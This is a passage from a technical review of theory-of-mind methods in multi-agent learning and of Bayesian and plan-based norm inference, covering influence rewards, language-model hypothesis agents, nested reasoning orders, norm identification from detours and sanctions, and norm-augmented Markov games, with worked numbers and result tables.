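The first probability is the prediction for *j* given what *k* actually did, and the second averages over everything that *k* might have done. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a neighbour goes to the orchard 90% of the time when I walk there and 10% of the time when I stay put. If I walk there half of the time, the neighbour goes 50% of the time overall. My influence when I walk is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, whereas it would be 0 if the neighbour ignored me.

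Jaques and colleagues also tried two simpler versions. In one, agents computed their influence directly from the other agents' policies instead of learning a model of them. In the other, agents exchanged messages and earned the extra reward when a message changed what another agent did. The table gives the final total reward for groups of five, including groups of the inequality-averse agents from Hughes and colleagues.

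| Agents | Clean Up | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary selfish learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequality-averse agents | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, using the others' actual policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Agents with a learned model did better than selfish learners in both worlds. They beat the inequality-averse agents only in Clean Up, but unlike those agents, they could not see one another's rewards. Agents that learned to predict others but earned no reward for influencing them did better than selfish learners and worse than agents that also earned that reward. Prediction may help here simply because it trains the network to track what other agents are doing.

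In one Clean Up group, a single agent received the influence reward. It moved only when it was going for an apple, so the others could infer from its movements whether there were apples beyond their view. But an agent can also influence a neighbour by blocking its path. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative, and that the result may depend on the environment and the weight given to the influence reward.

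### Hypothetical Minds: explanations in words

Inverse planning needs a list of possible goals, and ToMnet needs thousands of examples. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, use a large language model to supply the explanations. Their agent keeps a record of what each of the other players has done. From this record, the language model writes a hypothesis about a player's strategy, for example that the player always chooses rock. It then predicts the player's next choice from the new hypothesis and from the five best earlier ones. Once the player has acted, each hypothesis gets a new value:

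V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Here *r* is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. When a hypothesis reaches 0.7, the agent starts to plan around it. Until then, the language model keeps writing new hypotheses, with the best old ones as input so that it can improve on them.

A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to pass this threshold, with its value rising to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. A single error drops even a hypothesis with the maximum value of 1 to 0.4, below the threshold. The agent therefore reacts quickly when an opponent changes strategy, but it can lose confidence in a good hypothesis after one odd move.

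Cross and colleagues tested the agent in four Melting Pot worlds, which did not include Clean Up or Harvest. In the first, Running With Scissors, players collect resources that stand for rock, paper and scissors and then challenge each other. The second is an eight-player version of the same game. In the third, two cooks work on opposite sides of a kitchen counter. The fourth is a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table compares average rewards in some of the 30 test scenarios. OPRE is a reinforcement learner that trained on these worlds beforehand.

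| World | Other player | Hypothetical Minds | Best other language-model agent | OPRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running With Scissors | Always plays rock | 50.5 | 17.9 | 0.2 |
| Running With Scissors | Plays what would have beaten your last choice | 23.2 | 21.1 | −0.1 |
| Kitchen | Skilled partner | 628.3 | 402.9 | 21.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Copies your last choice (tit-for-tat) | 52.5 | 42.2 | 37.4 |
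| Prisoner's dilemma | Always cooperates | 78.7 | 87.2 | 102.5 |

Hypothetical Minds did well where success depended on working out a strategy. OPRE did best overall in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it collected resources more efficiently. Hypothetical Minds often crossed the map for resources it could have found nearby. Each average comes from only five episodes. When the researchers removed the scoring and revision of hypotheses, the language model, GPT-4, only sometimes found the right strategy by reasoning alone.

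An episode of 1,000 steps cost about $10 and took 45 minutes. The theory-of-mind module calls the language model eight times per use until a hypothesis passes the threshold, and twice per use after that. Expensive episodes therefore tended to be those where the agent was slow to find a good explanation, and they also earned less reward.

Later work has developed the idea in different ways. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) adapts the agent to model how people play rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents. *AutoToM* (2025) returns to explicit Bayesian models and has a language model propose the possible values of their hidden variables, such as what a character in a story believes.

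### When a correct prediction changes nothing

An agent can predict its partner correctly and still choose the wrong action. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) calls the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind. Most tests of language models measure only the literal kind.

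Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, measured the gap in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes. Their agent, BayesBeliefAgent, uses inverse planning to infer its partner's current task, such as chopping or washing up. It judges how likely a movement is under each task by using the routine it would follow to do that task itself. A language model plans the agent's own work. If the agent was confident about its partner's task but the partner's recent movements are very unlikely under that task, it interrupts its work and asks for a new plan.

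In the most open of three kitchens, BayesBeliefAgent identified its partner's task correctly 79% of the time, and ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent, did so 78% of the time. But even when its estimate was right, ProAgent chose or continued a task that didn't fit the partner's in 41% of decisions, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent.

Goel and colleagues then varied how the agent used its estimate. In the open kitchen, with partners who preferred plating and washing, the average rewards were:

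- no use of the estimate: 1,080
- telling the language model the estimate: 1,190
- using it only to decide when to interrupt: 1,405
- both: 1,533

Rewards varied by more than 400 points from run to run, so smaller differences may be due to chance. Hypothetical Minds scored 608 in the same setting. Across all nine combinations of kitchen and partner, the better of two versions of BayesBeliefAgent scored higher than Hypothetical Minds, but reinforcement learners trained for the game still scored higher in seven of the nine.

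### Does modelling others promote cooperation?

It is tempting to think that agents that understand each other will cooperate more. But a prediction only tells an agent what the other will do, and the best reply depends on the rewards. Freire, Arsiwalla and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Games Using Adaptive Feedback Control*, include an agent that learns to predict its opponent and then always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. With their payoffs for four simple games, its choices would be:

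| Game | If it predicts cooperation | If it predicts defection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect (3 instead of 2) | Defect (1 instead of 0) |
| Stag hunt | Cooperate (3 instead of 2) | Defect (1 instead of 0) |
| Hawk–dove | Defect (3 instead of 2) | Cooperate (1 instead of 0) |
| Harmony game | Cooperate (3 instead of 2) | Cooperate (1 instead of 0) |

If this agent correctly predicts that its opponent will cooperate, it also cooperates in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it exploits the opponent by defecting. An agent in Commons Harvest could similarly exploit a neighbour's restraint by predicting which apples the neighbour will leave and taking them.

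Predicting how the other agent will respond in later rounds can change an agent's best choice. Against a tit-for-tat player in the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection earns 3 once and then 1 per round, while constant cooperation earns 2 per round. Over ten rounds, defection earns 12 and cooperation earns 20. An agent that recognises the strategy therefore has a selfish reason to cooperate, which it would miss if it predicted only the next move.

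In Running With Scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Hypothetical Minds used its hypotheses to exploit predictable opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated fairly steadily with tit-for-tat players and forgave occasional defections, so the two did not get stuck in alternating retaliation. When a partner defected at first but was ready to reciprocate later, the agent defected until the partner changed and then returned to cooperating.

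*Readable Minds* (2026) examines language-model agents in long games of Texas Hold'em, where players have little reason to cooperate. It reports that only agents with a lasting memory gradually built models of their opponents, including models of how the opponents saw them. These agents also departed from the play that game theory recommends.

The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that modelling others helps an agent pursue whatever its rewards favour, and promotes cooperation where cooperation is the best response to what the others will do. Jaques and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since most of their agents' improvement came with an added reward for influencing other agents.

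### Nested reasoning

If other agents also predict, an agent may need to predict their predictions. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents by order. A zero-order agent treats its partner as part of the environment. A first-order agent assumes its partner is zero-order, a second-order agent assumes its partner is first-order, and so on. Each agent above order zero works out what such a partner would do and chooses the best response.

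More depth does not always help. In one of their games, two language-model agents choose between A and B for 15 rounds and score 5 points whenever they choose differently. Suppose both have just chosen A:

- A zero-order agent responds to its partner's last choice, A, and switches to B.
- A first-order agent expects its partner to switch to B and stays with A.
- A second-order agent expects its partner to stay with A and switches to B.

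A first-order agent therefore coordinates with a zero-order or second-order partner, and these pairs scored the full 75 points when they could remember only the previous round. Two first-order agents scored 0 because both stayed where they were every round. Two agents that were each zero-order or second-order also scored 0, because both kept switching. People have a similar problem when they meet in a narrow corridor and step to the same side.

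Mu and colleagues built an agent that estimates its partner's order of theory of mind. It predicts the partner's action under orders zero, one and two, and lowers an order's weight each time that order's prediction is wrong. With fixed partners, it scored between 70 and 75 points. Two copies of one version scored 0 together because each always relied on the order that had predicted best so far. Two copies of another version, which picks an order at random according to the weights, averaged 68 points.

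Matching orders mattered less when the game had three options and the language model's choices were more random. Two zero-order agents then averaged 40.5 points, while a first-order agent with a second-order partner, which should have been a good match, got only 46.5. The researchers made both changes at once, so it is unclear which was responsible.

They stop at the second order because deeper reasoning is demanding and studies suggest that people rarely go further. With two agents, each extra order adds one imagined decision, but the number grows much faster in larger groups. In a group of five, a first-order agent imagines the decisions of four others. A second-order agent also imagines how each of those four models four others, for a total of 4 + 16 = 20 decisions, and a third-order agent imagines 84. If every agent might have any of three goals, the totals become 12, 156 and 1,884.

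An agent can reuse many of these calculations when all agents see the same things, but far fewer when each has its own observations and beliefs.

### When several goals fit the same behaviour

Even a good inference method can leave several possible explanations for an agent's behavior. In one experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave a fifth of the agents a high penalty for walking, so these agents usually went to the nearest object. Given an example of an agent taking a long route to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the orange object in a new maze from any starting point. Given an example of an agent taking a nearby green object, it mostly predicted that the agent would again take whatever was close. The short trip was consistent with either a preference for green objects or a high walking penalty. The long trip was more informative because an agent with a high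 walking penalty would rarely have made it.

Sometimes an agent's behaviour contains no information about its goal. ToMnet could not infer which object a blind agent preferred, because the agent could not see the objects and so could not act on a preference. In other cases the information comes late. In one Running With Scissors scenario, a third of the opponents change strategy after two encounters. Before that, they behave exactly like some of the opponents that never change.

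More observations help only if they come from situations where the candidate goals would lead to different actions. For example, if a villager always walks past an apple tree, offering them an apple can help show whether they want one.

An observer's list of possible explanations can also omit the right one. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed explanations, so one of them may seem nearly certain even if none is correct. A language model can suggest more explanations when the existing ones predict badly, but somebody still has to think of the right kind. If the newcomer considers only tastes, she will mistake a villager who leaves the apples alone because of a norm for one who dislikes apples.

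## Noticing behaviour that an agent's goals do not explain

An observer who knows what an agent wants can notice when the agent passes it up, and a norm may be the reason. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such evidence "apparent violations of self-interest". A norm may also explain acts that take time or effort but bring no visible reward, such as leaving an orchard to clean a river. The observer's confidence that a norm exists should depend on how much the agent gave up and what else could explain the choice.

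### A detour in numbers

Suppose the villagers walk to a well every morning. The short route crosses a neighbour's land and is worth 5 to them, while a detour around the land is worth 3. If there is a norm against crossing, a villager who believes in it attaches a penalty of 4 to breaking it. This norm-violation cost lowers the value of the short route to 1. The newcomer assumes a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, which gives these probabilities for the detour:

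- without the norm: e³ / (e³ + e⁵) = 0.12
- with the norm: e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88

A detour is therefore about 7.4 times as likely if the norm exists as if it does not. The newcomer starts with a 0.05 probability that the norm exists, or odds of 1 to 19, and multiplies the odds by 7.4 for each detour she sees. The probability rises to 0.28 after one detour, 0.74 after two and 0.96 after three. Each time she sees someone take the short route, she divides the odds by 7.4, which cancels the effect of one detour.

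These figures depend heavily on the value of the short route relative to the detour. The table keeps the short route's value at 5 and varies the detour's.

| Value of the detour | Probability without the norm | Probability with the norm | Belief after three detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.07 |

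In the last row the detour is the better route anyway, so the newcomer learns almost nothing.

### One villager or three

So far, chance has been the only alternative to a norm as an explanation for the detour, but a villager might also simply like the route, perhaps for the view. Suppose the newcomer assigns a probability of 0.05 to each villager having this taste, and that the taste makes a detour exactly as likely as the norm would.

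If she sees one villager take the detour three times, she has to compare 0.05 × 0.88³ for the norm with 0.05 × 0.88³ for the taste. The two are equal, and they stay equal however long she watches him. If she sees three villagers take it once each, the norm still needs only one assumption, but the other explanation now needs three separate people to share a taste:

(0.05 × 0.88³) / (0.05³ × 0.88³) = 400

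The evidence favours the norm over three separate tastes by 400 to 1, but the norm is less than 400 times as likely as its absence, because one villager may have the taste while the other two took the detour by chance. Counting every such combination, the newcomer assigns the norm a probability of about 0.90 after seeing three villagers take the detour once each, and about 0.50 after seeing one villager take it three times.

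*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) reviews methods for identifying norms. It lists as an open problem how to tell a personal norm from a group norm when only one agent can be observed. Observing several agents helps only if their tastes are independent. For example, three sisters who grew up walking the same path would be weaker evidence of a group norm than three strangers.

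### How people infer norms

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people reason in a similar way, treating desires as individual and norms as shared. They tested a simpler model than the one above. It uses only yes-or-no variables for whether the norm exists, whether a person wants to do something, and whether they do it, with no routes or values of β. One person, the actor, can follow or break the norm, and another, the judge, can object if the actor breaks it.

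They recruited 200 people in the United States through an online platform and gave them two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table although there is a place to return it, and Casey can either ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy can object or stay silent. For each story, the researchers divided the participants into five groups. Four groups estimated the quantities the model needs, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if the norm existed but Bailey didn't want to. The fifth inferred norms and desires from what the characters did, and the researchers compared these answers with the model's.

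The table shows how closely the inferences from each of three versions of the model, and from two stripped-down ones, correlated with the participants' average answers.

| Version | Tray story | Litter story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norms affect both desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
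| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In both stories, belief in the norm fell when the actor broke it and rose again when the judge objected. Tan and Ong favour the version in the first row, which has the highest average correlation. The participants' estimates also support it, because they thought a norm would make people more likely to want to return their trays, and more likely to return them even if they didn't want to. But in the tray story, the desires-only version did just as well, so a high correlation is weak evidence that people use this particular model.

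The experiment also provides little evidence about how people infer a norm from a detour. Many participants were already certain that the norm existed, so their belief could rise little when someone complied. The questions named the norm, so participants did not have to think of it themselves. Each story had only one actor, so the experiment did not test the advantage of seeing three people rather than one. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the experiment in a more alien setting, where participants have no idea what the norms might be.

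### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

Artificial observers need some way to generate candidate norms. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, describe a method that they first presented at a workshop in 2013. The observer needs recordings of what agents did and a library of the plans available to everyone, but it does not need to see any sanctions. For each recording, it takes four steps:

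1. Work out which plan the agent was following, and towards what goal.
2. List the other plans in the library that lead from the same starting point to the same goal.
3. Mark everything the agent did as possibly obligatory and certainly not forbidden.
4. Mark everything that appears only in the other plans as possibly forbidden.

Across many recordings, the observer keeps an action as an obligation only if agents took it every time, and as a prohibition only if they could have taken it but never did.

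In the paper's example, a norm forbids travellers from passing through London. Suppose people flying from Aberdeen to Paris can change in London or Amsterdam, and all of them choose Amsterdam. The observer lists a ban on London and a duty to go through Amsterdam. If one traveller then changes in London, the observer deletes both, and the duty never returns to the list.

To handle violations, Oren and Meneguzzi add a version that counts the evidence for and against each candidate norm and keeps the norm if the ratio of for to against exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 5, this version would keep the ban on London after one violation in ten trips but drop it after two. Their published pseudocode never adds to the count against an obligation, apparently by mistake, so as written it would treat almost anything an agent had ever done as a possible obligation.

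The paper mentions only one test, which is unpublished and comes without figures. In that test, a simpler version of the method found the norms of a simulated road network when every driver complied, but it produced many false obligations when it had few recordings.

The method's main weakness is that it ignores how attractive the alternatives were. If all drivers avoid a road because it is full of potholes, the observer concludes that the road is forbidden. It would draw the same conclusion from every row in the table of detours above. Places that drivers can reach only by crossing a forbidden area also look forbidden, though Oren and Meneguzzi point out that this is harmless because a compliant agent could never get there.

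### Working back from a sanction

Savarimuthu and colleagues developed methods that identify norms by starting from sanctions. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, by Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, describes these methods and compares them with its own. The observer needs a record of events and must be able to recognise an angry shout or a fine as a sanction before it knows what the sanction is for.

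To find a prohibition, the observer collects the events that came shortly before each sanction and looks for those that recur. Obligations are harder to find because an agent is sanctioned for something it did not do. The observer therefore looks for similar sequences that ended without a sanction. Suppose people get scolded when they draw water from the well and walk away, but not when they close the lid before leaving. Closing the lid is then a candidate obligation, and the observer can ask another agent to confirm it.

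With this approach, the observer doesn't need a model of what anyone wants, but must see people break norms and others object. In a village where everyone complies, the observer has no evidence to learn from. Someone who punishes out of spite can also mislead the observer.

### Scoring each norm against no norm

Cranefield and colleagues combine evidence from plans and sanctions. Their agents travel through a network of 35 places. The candidate norms are rules such as "never visit this place" or "after this place, go straight to that one". The observer knows each agent's goal and the routes that lead to it. For every candidate norm, it keeps the odds that the norm exists rather than there being no norms at all:

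new odds = old odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norms)

In the experiments, a witness sees a violation with probability 0.99 and then punishes it with probability 0.99. At each step, there is also a 0.01 chance of a punishment unrelated to norms. If an agent takes a step that would break a candidate norm and a punishment follows, the odds of that norm rise by a factor of about 98. If no punishment follows, they fall by a factor of about 50.

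The route an agent takes is also evidence. Suppose there are four routes, the candidate norm forbids one of them, and agents try to comply 99% of the time. Seeing an agent on a permitted route multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.33, because a compliant agent has only three routes to choose from. Seeing one on the forbidden route divides the odds by 100. With the evidence from punishment included, a punished violation leaves the odds almost unchanged, while an unpunished one divides them by about 5,000.

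The factor of 1.33 is much smaller than the 7.4 for the villagers' detour because these experiments treat all routes as equally attractive. Cranefield and colleagues expect the observer to learn faster if it considers that agents prefer routes that require less effort.

They compared the three methods by having a learner act on the norms it had inferred. Precision is the percentage of the learner's plans that comply with the real norms. Recall is the percentage of compliant plans that the learner still considers permissible. The table gives precision and then recall, both measured after 20 observations.

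| Probability of violation | Bayesian scoring | Mining sanctions | Plan recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 65, 96 | 45, 5 | 0, 0 |
| 30% | 67, 85 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 60% | 62, 81 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 100% | 57, 74 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The two older methods did badly because they inferred so many norms that hardly any plan seemed permissible. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the test norms came from their own method's language, which may have put the older methods at a disadvantage.

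Even the best learner broke norms in about a third of its plans. With violations at 1%, its precision was already 63% after one observation and hardly improved over the next nineteen, while its recall rose from 43% to 96%. The learner mostly learned what it was allowed to do and made little progress on what to avoid.

Different norms can produce the same behaviour. If an agent can get from *a* to *d* only through *b* or *c*, a ban on going to *b* has the same effect as a duty to go to *c*. An observer cannot tell the two apart by watching for longer unless a third route opens.

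### False alarms

An observer can be wrong about what agents want. Suppose the villagers' detour runs through pleasant shade and is worth 6 to them, while the newcomer still thinks it is worth 3. Even without a norm, the villagers would take it 73% of the time. In ten walks she might see seven detours and three crossings, which would raise her belief in the norm from 0.05 to 0.99. Watching more villagers would not correct the mistake, because she is wrong about all of them in the same way.

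There may also be an obstacle that the observer cannot see, such as a bog on the neighbour's land. In *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, Uchiyama (2026) proposes that people who cannot explain an action by any familiar goal may start to look for hidden facts about the environment. For example, someone who has never heard of a postal service sees a person push an envelope into a box, and might infer that the box does something. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper does not test it with an experiment.

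Uchiyama argues that people can check such a guess only by exploring. The newcomer would have to walk onto the land, which would break the norm if there is one. She could instead watch whether the owner walks there. A bog would stop the owner too, but the property norm in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's village applies only to other people's land.

Incompetence can also look like restraint. A villager may not know the short route, or may choose almost at random. If β is really 0.1, so that her choices are nearly random, a detour is only 1.2 times as likely with the norm as without it, and three detours should raise the newcomer's belief in the norm from 0.05 to only 0.09. If the newcomer wrongly assumes that β is 1, that belief will rise to 0.96. An observer who assumed that Perolat and colleagues' untrained agents were experts might have inferred a conservation norm from the apples they left behind.

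Current language models sometimes mistake a harmless habit for a norm. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether models can infer norms by interacting with other agents. It took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the background agents an irrelevant habit, such as moving one step and then waiting one. The model did as well as before on most of the norms but worse on two that forbade using a particular door. In one of these cases, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door. The pauses were consistent across agents, but nobody ever punished an agent for not pausing.

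### Missed norms

A norm has almost no visible effect on behaviour when it coincides with self-interest. If a neighbour's land is covered in nettles, everyone walks round it anyway, so a norm against crossing it becomes visible only after somebody clears them. A newcomer who arrives before then cannot learn the norm by watching where the villagers walk, and may break it once crossing becomes worthwhile.

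An observer may also stop believing in a real norm too easily after a rare violation, and this risk grows with the norm-violation cost it assumes. With a cost of 10 instead of 4, the newcomer would expect almost no one to cross if the norm existed. A single crossing would then divide the odds that the norm exists by about 2,600, while a detour would multiply them by only 8.4, so it would take nearly four detours to offset one crossing. Oren and Meneguzzi's basic method is more extreme, since it permanently rules out an obligation once someone has broken it.

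Alcaraz notes that methods based on observation may struggle to find prohibitions that everybody obeys, because there are no violations to detect. An observer that reasons from what agents want can still find such a prohibition, provided it knows the forbidden act was tempting.

### When someone breaks a known norm

At first the newcomer expected the villagers to take the short route, so their detours needed explaining. Once she believes there is a norm against crossing the land, she expects detours and is surprised when a villager crosses it. She may have been wrong about the norm, he may be breaking it, or he may have the owner's permission.

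If her belief was 0.96, one crossing lowers it to 0.74. The bystanders' reaction can matter more than the crossing. With the probabilities that Cranefield and colleagues use for sanctions, an objection would raise her belief above 0.99, and silence would lower it to about 0.05. The 0.05 figure depends on the assumption that bystanders notice and punish nearly every violation. If they punish only half, silence lowers her belief only to 0.59.

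An agent that treats an act as a violation must still decide how to respond. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes that agents keep models of one another and compare them over time. In its example, two agents who each follow a norm conditionally lose contact for a while, and when they meet again, one breaks the norm. Before punishing it, the other could take its perspective and find out whether its preferences have changed. If those preferences are conditional in the way Bicchieri describes, time spent among people who ignored the norm might be enough to explain the change.

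## A Bayesian agent that learns norms as rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built an agent that infers norms from what others do and then follows them. It stores each norm as a short formal rule, which it uses to judge past behaviour, predict what others will do and plan its own actions. The idea that a norm is a constraint shared by a whole group comes from Tan and Ong's model of human judgement. Tan and Zhi-Xuan are the same person, whose name the two papers print in different orders.

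### Adding norms to a Markov game

The agent plays what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call a norm-augmented Markov game. To the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary Markov game, it adds:

- a set of possible norms ν, where ν(h) is 1 if the history *h* breaks the norm and 0 if not
- for each agent, a starting belief P(ν) in every possible norm
- for each agent, a norm-violation cost C(ν) for every possible norm

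In this model, an agent that believes in a norm believes that the agents as a group comply with it at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time. Four agents playing for 300 steps have 1,200 occasions to comply, so an ε of 0.01 would allow 12 violations. The starting belief in a set of norms is the product of the starting beliefs in each norm in the set.

This definition includes neither expectations nor sanctions. Read literally, it would make Bicchieri's example of wearing winter coats in Pittsburgh a norm, since nearly everyone there wears one. This looseness matters when the agent starts learning.

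Each agent then maximises its ordinary reward minus the violation costs it expects:

R′(h) = R(s, a, s′) − Σ_N P(N | h) × Σ_ν C(ν)ν(h)

The inner sum adds the costs of the norms in *N* that the agent has just broken. The outer sum averages this over every set of norms that might be in force, weighted by the agent's belief in each set. Suppose an apple is worth 1, the violation cost is 1, and the agent is 60% sure that a norm forbids taking it. Taking the apple is then worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

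Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also define a set of norms as stable when all agents have the same beliefs about the norms, nearly always comply with the ones they believe in, and have nothing to gain by changing their policies. If the agents believe in a norm strongly enough, a sufficiently high violation cost guarantees its stability. This is true of any norm, even a pointless one, so stability is not evidence that a norm is beneficial.

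### Writing a norm as a rule

A prohibition has two parts: the actions it covers, and a description of the result it forbids. The rule against picking apples on other people's land looks like this:

Prohib = Move(m, c)

Post = Apl(c) ∧ Foreign(c)

In words, agent *m* must not move to a square *c* that holds an apple and lies on foreign land. The symbol ∧ means "and". Agents pick an apple by stepping onto its square, so the rule only needs to restrict movement.

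An obligation has three parts: a condition that triggers it, a result that the agent has to achieve, and a time limit τ. The cleaners' duty is:

Pre = Dirt(r) > 0.3 ∧ Look(m) = C

Post = Cleaned(m, r)

τ = 20

If more than 30% of the river *r* is dirty and agent *m* looks like a cleaner, *m* must clean the river within 20 steps. An observer can check a prohibition from a single step, but to check an obligation it has to remember when the condition arose.

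The difference is partly one of wording, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge, because negating the result turns either kind of norm into the other.

Most of the 68 candidate norms are combinations of a few interchangeable parts. For example, combining seven levels of dirt with three appearances gives 21 possible cleaning duties, and combining five time limits with the same three appearances gives 15 possible duties to pay someone.

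### Planning with two kinds of norm

Prohibitions are easy to plan for because breaking one only reduces the reward for a step. Obligations are harder because they may take many steps to fulfill, without any reward along the way. The agent therefore switches between two planning modes.

In reward-oriented planning, the agent collects apples and takes into account the penalty for breaking prohibitions, but ignores obligations. When an obligation's condition arises, it switches to obligation-oriented planning, where apples no longer count and it gets a reward of 1 for achieving the required result. It is still penalized for each action and each broken prohibition. If several obligations arise, the agent queues them and handles them in order.

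In both modes, the agent uses the model-based calculation described earlier, averaging over what might happen next. Every two steps, it simulates up to 20 steps ahead and improves its value estimates only for the states it reaches, a method called real-time dynamic programming. The discount factor is 0.9. Each action carries a penalty of 0.01, and breaking a prohibition carries a penalty of 1, equal to the value of an apple.

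Consider a cleaner that is certain of both rules above, on a day when the river is 25% dirty:

1. It sees an apple one step away on a neighbour's land and another three steps away on its own. The neighbour's apple is worth 1 − 1 − 0.01 = −0.01. Its own is worth 0.78 after discounting and the cost of walking, so it heads there. Without the property norm, it would take the nearer apple first, for 0.99.
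2. The river passes 30%, which triggers the cleaning duty. The cleaner stops valuing apples and plans a route to the water.
3. The permitted route takes five steps and a cleaning action, for a value of 0.54. A shorter route would take three steps and a cleaning action, for 0.69, but its first step is onto one of the neighbour's apples. The violation cost brings that route down to −0.31, so the cleaner takes the longer one.
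4. It cleans the river, which completes the duty, and goes back to looking for apples. If the river is still more than 30% dirty, the condition still holds and the duty begins again.

This cleaner never prepares for a duty that has not yet arisen. It may wander to the far end of the map while the river is 29% dirty and then be unable to return within 20 steps. The reward for obligation-oriented planning also omits the time limit, so the cleaner hurries only because discounting and action costs make a later success worth less.

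### Following a norm one is unsure of

Unlike the cleaner, a newcomer is uncertain of the norms, so the reward formula above would require it to average over every possible set of norms, which is too much calculation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan try two shortcuts. With thresholding, an agent complies with a norm only once its belief in that norm reaches a fixed level, which they set at 0.95. With sampling, an agent draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, follows that set for 10 or 15 steps, and then draws again.

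The table shows how much an apple is worth to each kind of agent when taking it may break a norm. The apple would otherwise be worth 1, and the violation cost is 1.

| Belief in the norm | Averaging | Thresholding | Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 in 5% of draws, otherwise 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 in 50% of draws, otherwise 1 |
| 0.94 | 0.06 | 1 | 0 in 94% of draws, otherwise 1 |
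| 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 in 96% of draws, otherwise 1 |

A thresholding agent behaves predictably, but when it is 94% sure that a norm exists, it still takes the apple as if there were none. Its threshold also stays the same whatever is at stake. If the penalty for a violation were 10, an averaging agent would leave the apple alone once its belief passed 10%, whereas a thresholding agent would keep picking until it was 95% sure.

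Sampling makes an agent less consistent but lets it try out norms that it doubts. With 68 candidates and a belief of 0.05 in each, a draw contains 3.4 norms on average. Sampling is useful in a group where everyone is new, because thresholding agents would all wait for evidence that nobody was providing. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore use sampling when they study how norms arise and pass between generations, and thresholding when a single newcomer joins an established group.

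Sampling can make an agent abandon a duty halfway through. Suppose a cleaner is 80% sure of the cleaning norm, draws a new set of norms every 10 steps, and needs two of those periods to finish the job. The cleaning norm has to be in both draws, which happens only 0.8² = 64% of the time.

### How the agent updates its beliefs

The newcomer watches the others at every step. For each candidate norm, it uses the planning method above to calculate how an agent following that norm would value the available actions. It turns these values into action probabilities with a Boltzmann policy (β = 1), then applies Bayes' rule.

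In a simplified case, a villager stands next to a neighbour's apple and can take it or leave it. Taking it is worth 1 without the norm and 0 with it, and leaving it is worth 0 in both cases. A villager would therefore leave the apple 27% of the time without the norm and 50% of the time with it. Each apple left alone multiplies the odds of the norm by 1.86, and each apple taken divides them by 1.46. The newcomer's probability for the norm starts at 0.05 and reaches 0.95 after ten apples in a row are left alone.

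These observations are weaker evidence than the villagers' detour in the previous section, because here the violation cost only cancels the attraction of the apple. The newcomer makes up for this by having many of them, since it sees what all the others do at every step.

The calculation uses the shortcut mentioned earlier of treating the other agents as if they already knew the norms for certain. As a result, an apple taken by another newcomer who hasn't learned the rule yet counts as much against the norm as an apple taken by an elder.

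*Reading the Room* (2026) makes a similar assumption. A language model joins a series of debates governed by a hidden conversational norm, and its instructions state that the established members know the norm. But the model also has to infer separately what each member takes the norm to be, and whether that member is teaching or enforcing it. A newcomer that tracks this for each member could notice that two members have different versions of the norm, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agent cannot store that information.

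### What it costs to update each norm separately

Even with this shortcut, an exact calculation is infeasible, because any combination of the 68 candidate norms might be in force, which gives 2⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁰, possible sets. The agent therefore uses a mean-field approximation. It maintains 68 beliefs, one for each norm, and updates each separately, as if the norms were independent. When it updates its belief in a norm, it predicts the other agents' behaviour by assuming that norm is the only one in force.

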